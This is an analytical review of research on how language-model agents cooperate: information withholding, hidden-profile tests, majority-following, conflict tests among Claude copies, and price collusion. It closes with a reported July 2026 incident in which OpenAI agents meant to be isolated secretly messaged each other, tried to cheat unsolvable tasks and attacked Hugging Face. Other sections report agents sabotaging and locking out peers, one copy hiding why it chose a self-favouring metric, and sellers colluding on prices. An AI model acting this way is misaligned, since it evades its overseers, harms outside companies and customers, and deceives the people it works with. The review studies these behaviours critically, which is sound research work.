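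The agents also wrote down private thoughts before acting. A keyword search found explicit talk of withholding information or using it as leverage in 39% of o3's thoughts, but in none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. One o3 agent wrote that a piece of information would be "a great bargaining chip". The prompt asked the agents to maximise the group's revenue, not their own, although holding back information could be a sensible selfish strategy if the other agents only give information in exchange for something.

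### Unwilling or overloaded?

The results for o3-mini don't fit this explanation. Its groups completed half of the possible tasks in normal play, which required them to help each other. When software made their requests for them, they completed only 17%. Automating the requests should not make the agents less willing to help.

More likely, the agents couldn't cope with so many messages. Every round, the software sends the listed holders a request for each missing piece. For o3-mini, messages per completed task rose from 4.4 to 23.3. Its reply rate fell from 95% to 77%, and it submitted only 61% of the tasks for which it already had all four pieces, compared with 95% in normal play. Submitting a finished task earns the agent money, so even a selfish agent has no reason to delay. The search for talk of withholding and leverage found it in only 0.1% of o3-mini's private thoughts.

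GPT-5-mini's results support the same conclusion. When requests were automated, its output halved, even though it answered a larger share of them (65%, up from 45%). A low score in this condition therefore does not by itself show that a model is unwilling to help.

What o3's agents wrote strengthens the case that they withheld information. But in normal play, o3 also submitted just 45% of the tasks for which it had all the information it needed. If it had submitted all of them, its groups would have completed about 77 tasks instead of 34 without sharing any more information.

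Some of the figures are also unstable. In the analysis of private thoughts, o3-mini completed 27 tasks per run, fewer than o3's 34, but in the main results it completed 103. DeepSeek-R1 reached 76% of the maximum in games of 10 rounds, 46% in games of 20 and 68% in games of 30, which is hard to explain by any fixed level of skill or goodwill.

The correlation of 0.16 between rating and performance is also weak evidence, because it rests on only eight models. Each model worked only with copies of itself, so we can't tell whether o3 would do worse than o3-mini with the same partners.

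### What instructions and bonuses changed

Yadav and colleagues then tried two small changes. One added the best policy to the prompt as three steps: request what you need, send what others request, and submit as soon as you can. The other paid the sender $1,000 for each piece it shared, a tenth of what a task earns. The table shows the average number of completed tasks.

| Model | Normal play | Three-step instructions | Bonus for sharing |
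|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 165 | 163 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 140 | 126 |
| o3-mini | 103 | 129 | 123 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 166 | 137 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79 | 157 | 137 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | 75 | 68 |
| o3 | 34 | 63 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 19 | 14 |

DeepSeek-R1 did as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro when given the three-step instructions, so it was already capable of working at that level. Its normal score reflected what it did without explicit instructions on the policy. GPT-4.1-mini stayed far behind no matter what the researchers tried, which suggests that it lacked the skill.

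The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, which is consistent with its agents having been indifferent to helping, but much of the improvement came from the agents finishing their own work. With the bonus, o3's reply rate rose only from 60% to 69%, while the share of ready tasks it submitted rose from 45% to 77%. With the instructions, it submitted 73% of ready tasks and replied slightly less often than before.

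Normally the prompt also showed a board with each agent's revenue, which may have made the exercise look like a contest. When Yadav and colleagues removed the board, along with system messages and the agents' record of their own earlier thoughts, GPT-5-mini's output rose by about half and GPT-4.1-mini's doubled. Claude Sonnet 4's output fell by 15%, though that could be due to chance.

### Evidence split between agents

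In the company game, a directory lists what each agent knows. Agents often have to work this out without one, and psychologists have long used a test called the hidden profile to study how well groups of people do so. In this test, the facts given to everyone favour the wrong choice, and the facts that reveal the right one are split among the members, who don't know that they have different information.

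*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) gives an example in which four agents choose between three places of refuge. All four know that a bridge leads to West City, where hotels have supplies, and that a tunnel leads to East Town, which has shelter and volunteers. They also know that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill, so North Hill looks like the worst option.

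But one agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a massive fire is blocking the truck. Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel. North Hill still has a driveway, so it is the right choice.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports 400 tests of this kind for each of several Claude models. In each test, four copies of a model discussed a decision with two options, such as which candidate to hire, and then voted. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Groups of Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, chose the right option about 85% of the time, compared with 17 to 36% for groups of the other models. If a majority means at least three of the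 four votes, voting by coin toss would have produced a majority for the right option 31% of the time.

Anthropic concludes that more intelligent models perform better on this task. The main evidence is the wide gap between Mythos 5 and the other models, but Mythos 5 may differ from them in ways other than general capability.

Li and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta on 65 tasks and found a less regular pattern. Groups were right 30% of the time on average, compared with 81% for single agents with all the facts. Among Google's models, the stronger ones did better, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 67%, Flash at 55% and Flash-Lite at 39%. But versions of GPT-5 did not do much better than the older GPT-4.1-mini, although they were good at solving the tasks alone. Discussion did not help groups of GPT-5 Nano. A model's developer seems to matter as well as its capability,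 as it did for cooperation rates in social dilemmas.

Li and colleagues also gave three of the tasks to people. GPT-4.1 did better than people when working alone with all the facts (73% correct, compared with 60%), but worse when the facts were split among members of a group who had to discuss them (23%, compared with 39%).

The agents reasoned well enough once they had shared the facts. When the researchers made every agent disclose everything it knew in its first message, groups of GPT-4.1 rose from 4% to 93% on a set of 18 tasks, and groups of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 17% to 98%. Without this rule, agents tended to agree on the obvious option before any of them had mentioned the decisive facts.

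A milder rule was nearly as effective. For two rounds, each agent had to share one or two relevant facts and give a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each then summarised the evidence before voting. GPT-4.1 reached 80% on the same 18 tasks, more than any of the 15 models achieved on the full set without the rule. For these models, how a group ran its discussion could matter more than which model it used.

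Larger groups generally did worse. GPT-4.1 groups of three were right 51% of the time and groups of seven only 2%, though the tasks differed by group size. The effect was smaller in the company game. With 20 agents instead of 10, Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of the maximum fell from 79% to 73% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 65% to 51%, while o3's stayed at about 18%.

### Knowing whom to believe

An agent in a hidden-profile group has to take a lone member seriously when that member contradicts the apparent consensus. Anthropic also tested the opposite skill, doubting a source that doesn't deserve trust. In this test, one agent makes ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it can't see. It relies on four scouts, each of which reports on part of that world, and one of them lies at a fixed rate. The scouts' reports overlap, so an agent that compares them can eventually catch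 the liar, but nobody tells it that a scout might be unreliable.

Newer models did better at this. As the liar lied more often, Mythos 5 still made about 85% of its decisions correctly, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models, Anthropic's mid-range line, fell as low as 62%. Because the scouts were simple scripts, the experiment measures how well one agent judges what it hears, not how well a group works together. Still, that judgement helps an agent whose peers may be mistaken or dishonest.

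Anthropic warns that making agents generally more suspicious would help them deal with liars but hurt them in hidden-profile tasks, and that making them more trusting would do the reverse. Mythos 5 did well on both tests, so it must have been better at telling when to trust a source. This is some of the clearest evidence that a more capable model can be better at dealing with others, though it comes from one developer's comparison of its own models.

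### Building software together

Anthropic next had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a text-based fantasy game over 12 hours. Each agent had its own virtual machine and access to a shared forum and code repository. The agents proposed changes to the shared code in the form of pull requests, which the group could then merge into the main version. Anthropic tested five Claude models, each in groups of its own copies, and measured two things:

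- The merge rate is the share of pull requests that the group had merged by the end.
- Code sharing measures how much of the code in an agent's files other agents wrote. It is zero if an agent works only on files that nobody else touches, and close to one if it mostly makes small additions to other agents' files.

Agents running the two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, worked on the same files and often made conflicting changes, which they then abandoned. In groups of 80, the Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and the Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but both groups completed few of them.

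Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, an earlier Mythos model, merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5, the newest model in the test, had both a high merge rate and a fair amount of shared code. It belongs to a less powerful line than Opus and Mythos, so general capability alone does not explain the result.

Neither measure shows whether the group succeeded. Keeping to separate files can be a sensible way to divide work, and a group can merge every change and still produce a bad game. All the games were bad, with incomprehensible interfaces and speeds unsuited to people. Telling the agents which teams to form, or appointing one of them chief executive, made little difference. The experiment shows that newer models were better at avoiding conflicts, but not that they made better games.

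### Forty-five agents looking for vulnerabilities

Finding security flaws in software is easier to divide among agents, because one agent's failure doesn't spoil another's work. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instruction to search 15 open-source projects and set up a forum where they could coordinate. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each one was valid and new.

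A group of Mythos Preview agents found 266 vulnerabilities while generating 27 million tokens, the units of text that language models produce. When Anthropic instead assigned separate agents to chosen parts of the code and gave them no way to communicate, they found 21 vulnerabilities while generating 6.5 million tokens. The group found 9.9 vulnerabilities per million tokens and the separate agents found 3.2, so the group seems to have been about three times as efficient.

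But the separate agents had to look in each project's core directories, while the group could search anywhere and found about half of its vulnerabilities elsewhere. If we count only those in the core directories, the group's rate falls to about 4.9 per million tokens. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable on this measure. The separate agents found only 21 vulnerabilities, so the remaining difference could easily be chance.

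Testing whether talking to each other helped would require comparing the group with separate agents that were equally free to choose where to look. The agents in the group built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, which may have made them more effective. The two methods found only 12 of the same vulnerabilities, so using both finds more than using either alone.

A group of Opus 4.8 agents working in the same way found only 41 vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview may simply be better at finding them, so its larger total doesn't show that its agents coordinated better.

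### A thousand agents that agree

Copies of a model often make the same choice without trying to. In an early version of Anthropic's game-building test, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, August 2026) describes a different kind of agreement, in which agents start out divided and gradually converge.

*AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, *Science Advances*) is the research behind this news report. An earlier version, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), describes the method in detail. Half of the agents start with one meaningless label and half with another, such as "k" and "z". The experimenters then pick an agent at random, show it a list of all the other agents' choices and ask which label it supports. They repeat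 this until all agree or each agent has chosen about ten times. The agents have no memory, and the prompt doesn't ask them to agree.

For nearly all of the ten models, the probability that an agent chooses the first label follows the same curve:

$$P(m) = \frac{1}{2}\left[1 + \tanh(\beta m)\right]$$

Here m is the share of agents that support the first label minus the share that support the second. The number β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly a model follows the majority. Suppose 60% of the agents support the first label, so m is 0.2. If β is 0, an agent ignores the others and chooses at random. If β is 1, the agent joins the majority about 60% of the time, so the majority hardly grows. If β is 3, it joins about 77% of the time, and the majority grows quickly.

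For everyone to agree, agents must also rarely stray once most of them have converged. When all the others agree, an agent still picks the other label with a probability of about e^(−2β). In a group of N agents, this probability must be no more than roughly 1/N, so β must be at least half the natural logarithm of N. That is about 2 for a group of 50 and 3.5 for a group of 1,000. For most models, however, β shrinks as the group grows. Beyond a certain size, agreement would take so long that in practice it never happens.

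The largest group that could reach agreement was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well within its limit at 1,000, the largest group in the experiment. De Marzo and colleagues found that the limit grows exponentially with models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and on five other measures of ability. These estimates rest on few models, all from 2023 and 2024. The limits also depend somewhat on the prompt, since Llama 3 70B behaved very differently under two of the five wordings tested.

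In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) repeated the measurement with six models, some of them newer. He found no limit for Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek, but GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3 70B still had one. His limits are not comparable with the earlier ones (for GPT-4o, he gives about 900 instead of 80), but he too found that the strongest models could agree in the largest groups.

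Itkin also tested what causes the limit by telling GPT-4o how many agents supported each label, and its limit disappeared. He concludes that the limit comes from the difficulty of seeing a narrow majority in a long list, and has nothing to do with how agents influence each other. De Marzo and colleagues had rejected this explanation because even weak models could usually name the more common letter in a sequence of 501. GPT-3.5 Turbo identified the more common letter more often than GPT-4 Turbo, despite being much worse at reaching agreement.

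The two findings are compatible if models can identify the majority when asked, but don't always do so when they are only choosing a label. Itkin has some evidence for this. When he asked GPT-4o only which opinion was more common, its answers did not get worse as the list grew. If this explanation is right, the more capable models may be better at noticing what the others have chosen, which helps with coordination but is little evidence of their willingness to cooperate.

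AlphaGalileo's press release about the study, *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, compares the limit of 1,000 with the 150 to 200 people who can supposedly maintain a group without rigid rules. The human figure concerns lasting relationships, whereas the agents only had to agree on a label. They had no work to divide, no private information and no right answer to find. De Marzo told Öz that the results show only that "a basic ingredient is in place".

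Following the majority is useful when everyone needs to make the same choice but any choice will do, such as which side of the road to drive on. It is harmful in a hidden-profile task, because the early majority favours the wrong option. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) used the same procedure with meaningful opinions. Groups that started evenly split settled on one of the two opinions, but groups running on the same model could settle on the other if enough agents held it at the start. Whether this happened depended on the model and the pair of opinions. With one pair, it could happen in groups running on another model but did not happen in groups running on the small Llama 3.1 8B.

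## AI agents with conflicting goals, in tests and in a real incident

Agents that share a goal may still fail to pool what they know, and agents with conflicting goals must also decide when to stop pursuing their own. Anthropic tested how several of its models handle such a conflict. At OpenAI in July 2026, hundreds of agents with separate tasks organised themselves without permission and harmed an outside company.

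### Three copies and one program

Anthropic modelled its test on behaviour it had seen in real use. It told three copies of a Claude model to convert the same Python program, each into a different language, and didn't tell them about each other. Each copy worked from its own machine on the program, which was stored on a fourth. The copies had four hours, and Anthropic ran the test 120 times per model.

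All the models soon assumed that somebody was obstructing them on purpose. The copies stopped each other's programs, disabled each other's accounts and disguised their own code. Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds:

- Force: one copy locked the others out.
- Passivity: all but one copy gave up and refused to go on fighting.
- Truce: all three agreed to a settlement, by standing down or in some other way.
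- Unsettled: the conflict was still going on when time ran out.

With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Chance could shift the Mythos 5 figure by only a few percentage points, so it doesn't explain the difference. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models ended within two hours, but the two older models left dozens of conflicts unresolved.

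Copies of Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 often locked their rivals out before restoring the rivals' access and making peace. One Mythos Preview copy described a lock-out as "potentially harmful to real colleagues" but weighed this against an endless fight that would leave the program unusable. Anthropic says that more capable models can take forceful action more quickly. A rival that has just been locked out is in a poor position to bargain, so a truce reached this way may not reflect real agreement.

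In many of the successful truces, the copies left written apologies, removed their harmful code, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked for a human to step in. That was probably the best result for the people they worked for, but it left the conversions unfinished. If individual success means carrying out one's own instruction, a copy that permanently locked out its rivals did better than one that stood down. The truces are evidence of group success only if having a working program and ending the sabotage matters more than finishing any one conversion, which seems reasonable here.

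The test also used self-play, so Mythos 5 faced only copies of itself. We don't know what it would have done against copies of Opus 4.6, which tended to keep escalating. Its offers of peace might have failed, or it might have locked them out before they could respond.

### A contest that one side expected to win

In several runs, the Mythos 5 copies settled the matter with a tournament in which each would produce its version of the program and the one that performed best would stay. In the case Anthropic describes, the copy working in Rust, a language known for speed, looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but probably favour Rust. It called its proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled" and reminded itself not to be seen "metric shopping". The copies working in Go and TypeScript lost and gave up their claims.

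This took social skill, because the Rust copy had to work out what the others would accept and then choose an acceptable option that suited itself. The proposal also ended a destructive conflict, and performance is a sensible requirement for a program. Proposing the fair standard that most favours one's own client is an ordinary part of a negotiator's job.

It was also manipulative, because the Rust copy tried to hide why it had chosen the measure. Another language might have won if the measure had been ease of maintenance, for example. But the three copies had the same knowledge, so the other two could presumably guess that Rust would be fast. They may have accepted a contest they expected to lose because they preferred it to more fighting. If so, the concealment made little difference. The same tactic could work much better against a weaker model or a person who didn't know the languages.

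Anthropic calls the tournament a "self-negotiated commitment device", but it doesn't seem to have bound the agents to the result. The settlement held only because the losers accepted it. Their restraint also had a downside, since each had instructions from a user who had never agreed to let a tournament decide.

### Does coordination follow from intelligence?

Anthropic concludes from these and its other experiments that "Coordination doesn't naturally emerge from stronger intelligence". It even describes a model's readiness to act for the common good as orthogonal to its other capabilities, which would mean the two are unrelated.

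Its own results don't support that stronger wording, because capability and success with peers went together in these experiments. Mythos 5, which Anthropic introduced in June 2026 as the most capable model it had trained, almost always reached a truce and did best in the hidden-profile test.

The evidence well supports the weaker claim that capability doesn't guarantee coordination. The Mythos models were quick to use force before they made peace. Opus 4.6 belongs to a more powerful line than Sonnet 4.6, yet Anthropic names both as the models that most often failed to consider other agents' goals. When agents built a game together, Sonnet 5 was better than the more powerful Mythos Preview at sharing the work while still finishing it.

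Where newer models did better, the reason may be that Anthropic trained them to cooperate, not that they are more intelligent. A company that expects its agents to work alongside other agents has good reason to do this, and Anthropic does not report how the training of these models differed. Opus 4.8 settled its conflicts far more reliably than Opus 4.6, but it is both more capable and more recently trained, so the comparison fits either explanation. A better test would train two copies of a model in the same way, except that only one would practise working with other agents.

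In Anthropic's account, a truce depends on both ability and disposition. An agent has to consider how others see the situation and foresee how they will react, which a more capable model should find easier. It also needs the judgement to stop and defer to a human when its instructions no longer make sense. Anthropic says all its models understand in the abstract that sources have their own interests and that a consensus can be wrong, but don't act on this unless prompted. DeepSeek-R1 showed a similar gap in the company game, where it did far better once its instructions spelled out what to do.

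### When copies think alike

Copies tend to make the same choice even on tasks with countless options. When Anthropic asked agents to write short fiction on any subject, several of them, in separate runs, called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When it asked a group to build something impressive, over half chose one of the same two kinds of program. They then ran into similar failures, although they could have warned each other.

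Agents that think alike are more likely to make the same mistake together. Suppose each of ten agents has a 10% chance of making a bad decision. On average, one of them will make it, whether or not they think alike. But all ten will make it together once in ten cases if they always choose alike, and only once in ten billion if they decide independently. More intelligence may reduce the 10%, but it won't make the agents' mistakes independent.

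Players who know that they reason alike have an argument for cooperating, but reasoning alike can also lead them to defect. In Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma, copies of the same model could talk to each other. They settled on the same strategy and then all defected at the same time, which lowered everyone's rewards.

Something similar happened when agents shared a system that could handle only a limited number of jobs. With no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. Frequent requests help an agent if no others make them, but when all the agents do, none gets ahead and the queue stops working.

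Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on rules, though it expects the result to depend on the agents' instructions and on how inclined the model is to collaborate. It also expects real-world agents to be less alike than the ones it tested, because they will have different histories and will not all run on Claude.

Being alike may also help agents succeed at other people's expense. In a Bertrand game, several sellers offer the same product and customers buy from the cheapest. Anthropic gave groups of three to eight agents the same wholesale price, 10, and told each to maximise its own profit. In a single-round game, sellers should in theory undercut each other until the price is barely above 10.

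Repetition makes higher prices possible. Suppose three sellers all charge 20 and share 90 customers, so that each earns 300 a round. A seller that drops its price to 19.99 gets all 90 customers and earns about 899, but only once if the others respond by cutting their prices to 10 for good. More generally, if n sellers share a profit of Π each round and another round follows with probability δ, keeping the price high is worthwhile if

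$$\frac{\Pi}{n(1-\delta)} \geq \Pi, \quad \text{so} \quad \delta \geq 1 - \frac{1}{n}$$

Three sellers need a probability of at least 67%, and eight need 87.5%. As in the prisoner's dilemma, a low price remains an equilibrium, so the sellers must settle on the high one, which may be easier for copies that reason alike.

When Anthropic gave the agents a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When it removed all direct communication, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but the evidence is weaker because fierce competition would also produce identical prices. To tell the two apart, we would need to know how far above 10 the prices stayed, which Anthropic does not report.

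When sellers collude successfully, they succeed as a group at their customers' expense. Each sale at 20 instead of 10 moves 10 from a customer to a seller. Customers who would have paid 15 buy nothing, so they lose out and no one gains. A group's score doesn't include effects on outsiders, so agents can get better at dealing with each other while doing more harm to people outside the group.

### Twelve hundred agents that were supposed to work alone

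In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task, and meant to keep them isolated. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for each other. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

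Most of what we know about how the agents coordinated comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to OpenAI for six days. The three analysed the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of what agents had done and thought.

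The agents had different tasks, but their situation was much closer to pure common interest than to a social dilemma. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed. Many agents had concluded that their task was impossible and were looking for a way to cheat. A method that worked for one agent might work for hundreds, and no agent's success reduced another's score. The agents also hoped that Hugging Face's systems would reveal how the test was scored.

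Cooperation still took effort, and an agent could have left the work to others, but METR noticed hardly any such free-riding. Agents shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and they rarely traded favours explicitly. By contrast, o3 often failed to share information in the company game. The two cases differ in the model, the task and the incentives, so they don't establish a trend.

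One agent posted a request for ideas about its task, and within three hours 53 agents had written 1,188 messages. METR found that agents often understood messages that seemed too terse to make sense alone. It suggests that they shared context because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Being alike may have helped them here, although it causes trouble in a crowded queue.

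When the first agent was running low on computing budget, it handed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and much more budget left. The successor gave out work to hundreds of agents, but it sent only about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Other coordinators became more important later, and the agents had no formal authority over each other. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes the result as a sprawling hierarchy, which may make it sound more orderly than it was.

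The agents did develop rules under which an agent could claim ownership of shared work, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one case, a shared file disappeared and the agent that owned it did not answer. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could replace the file. It looked up how long a colleague had waited in a similar situation and announced a countdown. When nobody objected, it replaced the file, and the owner later thanked it.

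In another case, an agent asked the others for consent to email someone outside the group. One vetoed the idea as improper, and the first agent complied. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically. At least 19 agents posted the keys needed to check their signatures, and they sent 429 signed messages.

These rules resemble the institutions that Dafoe and colleagues list among the components of cooperation. The agents invented or borrowed them within a few days. The rules often worked badly. One agent invited objections to a risky plan but allowed only about 40 seconds for them. Other agents overwrote shared work or, according to OpenAI, ignored requests to pause.

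METR had to rely on AI agents to read most of the material. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, and METR warns that they may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the activity was.

METR believes that the group reached some milestones that even a long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. But it finds it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. During the period METR studied, they never found the general method of cheating they were looking for. OpenAI says that none of this work improved their scores. The agents cooperated readily, but they harmed Hugging Face, which had to deal with an intrusion into its systems.

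A few agents considered the outsiders. One refused to take part because it judged the attack malicious. Many others recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway, and METR found no agent that tried to alert a human. An agent can be strongly cooperative towards its peers and still disregard everyone else.

### Agents that gave up their own task

The group's research often depended on experiments that could end an agent's run or ruin its chance of passing. Coordinators looked for agents with little budget left and asked them to volunteer. One volunteer announced its experiment and never reported back. Within ten minutes, other agents were warning the group not to repeat the experiment.

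Some agents needed persuading. One that still had a very large budget wondered whether ending its run would forfeit its chance. The others urged it to go ahead, and it concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another had promised to take part, then tried to delay by two hours. A peer told it that it had no score left to lose and that the result would "save hundreds". It seems to have agreed to go ahead, though METR could not confirm that it did.

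These agents believed that they had already disqualified themselves, which made the sacrifice look cheap. Suppose an agent has a chance p of passing if it continues, and an experiment would raise the chances of N other agents by q each. If it values another agent's success at a fraction w of its own, it should volunteer when

$$wNq > p$$

If an agent has a 5% chance of success and its sacrifice would raise the chances of 400 others by 1 percentage point each, the sacrifice makes sense once its concern for others, w, is a little over 1%. Because such slight concern is enough, these cases are weaker evidence of altruism than the word "sacrifice" suggests. The agents were also wrong about what they stood to lose. OpenAI was not applying the check they feared, so some may have given up a score they could still have had.

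At least one agent put its own task ahead of the group. It proposed one series of risky experiments and prepared to run one itself, but withdrew after estimating that the danger to its task outweighed the benefit. By then, other agents had already taken that risk at its suggestion.

i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) reports three possible explanations from Or Rubin, who studies cooperation and social solidarity at Tel Aviv University. Developers train models to be agreeable, so an agent may give in when others keep pressing it. Models also learn from human writing, which is full of stories of solidarity and self-sacrifice. Finally, some developers train agents in groups and reward them for a shared result, in which case losing one agent can be worthwhile.

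Rubin presents all three as hypotheses. The first fits the agents that yielded after repeated pressure but not those that shared discoveries without being asked. None of the three requires the agents to be especially intelligent.

### Why the incident cannot settle the cause

OpenAI trains some of its models to delegate work to other agents and communicate with them. It believes the unauthorised communication began when the models carried this habit over to tasks they were supposed to do alone. An OpenAI researcher also told METR's team that the agents had learned to collaborate in training, though METR did not investigate this. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune that he was "not so surprised", since collaboration between agents is a trend in the industry (*OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months leading up to Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

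OpenAI's evidence for this is suggestive. Unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. But training also makes a model more capable, so greater intelligence could explain the increase too.

The incident doesn't show that intelligence caused the cooperation, because it offers no comparison with less capable agents in the same position. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a single internal research model, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI describes as comparable in scale.

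We can't tell even from the 95% and 5% which model's agents were more likely to join, because that depends on how many agents OpenAI launched on each. Agents on the research model would have been 19 times as likely to take part if OpenAI had launched equal numbers of both, but equally likely if 95% of all the agents it launched ran on that model. Any difference could also come from the models' training rather than their intelligence.

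The participants were also an unusual selection. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that an agent could be more likely to take part if its task was harder or if it reasoned more. An equally capable agent with an easy task might have finished before it found the messages.

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises computer systems during this kind of evaluation. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public version of ChatGPT. The test measures harmful conduct, not cooperation between agents, but it shows how much the same model's behaviour can change with its setting.

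A controlled experiment could recreate the incident using several models of different capability, each tested with and without earlier training in groups. All would get the same impossible tasks, the same budgets and a harmless way to leave messages. Weaker models might fail to find the messages, find them but organise poorly, or cooperate just as readily but achieve less. Only the last result would suggest that the willingness to cooperate came from something other than intelligence.
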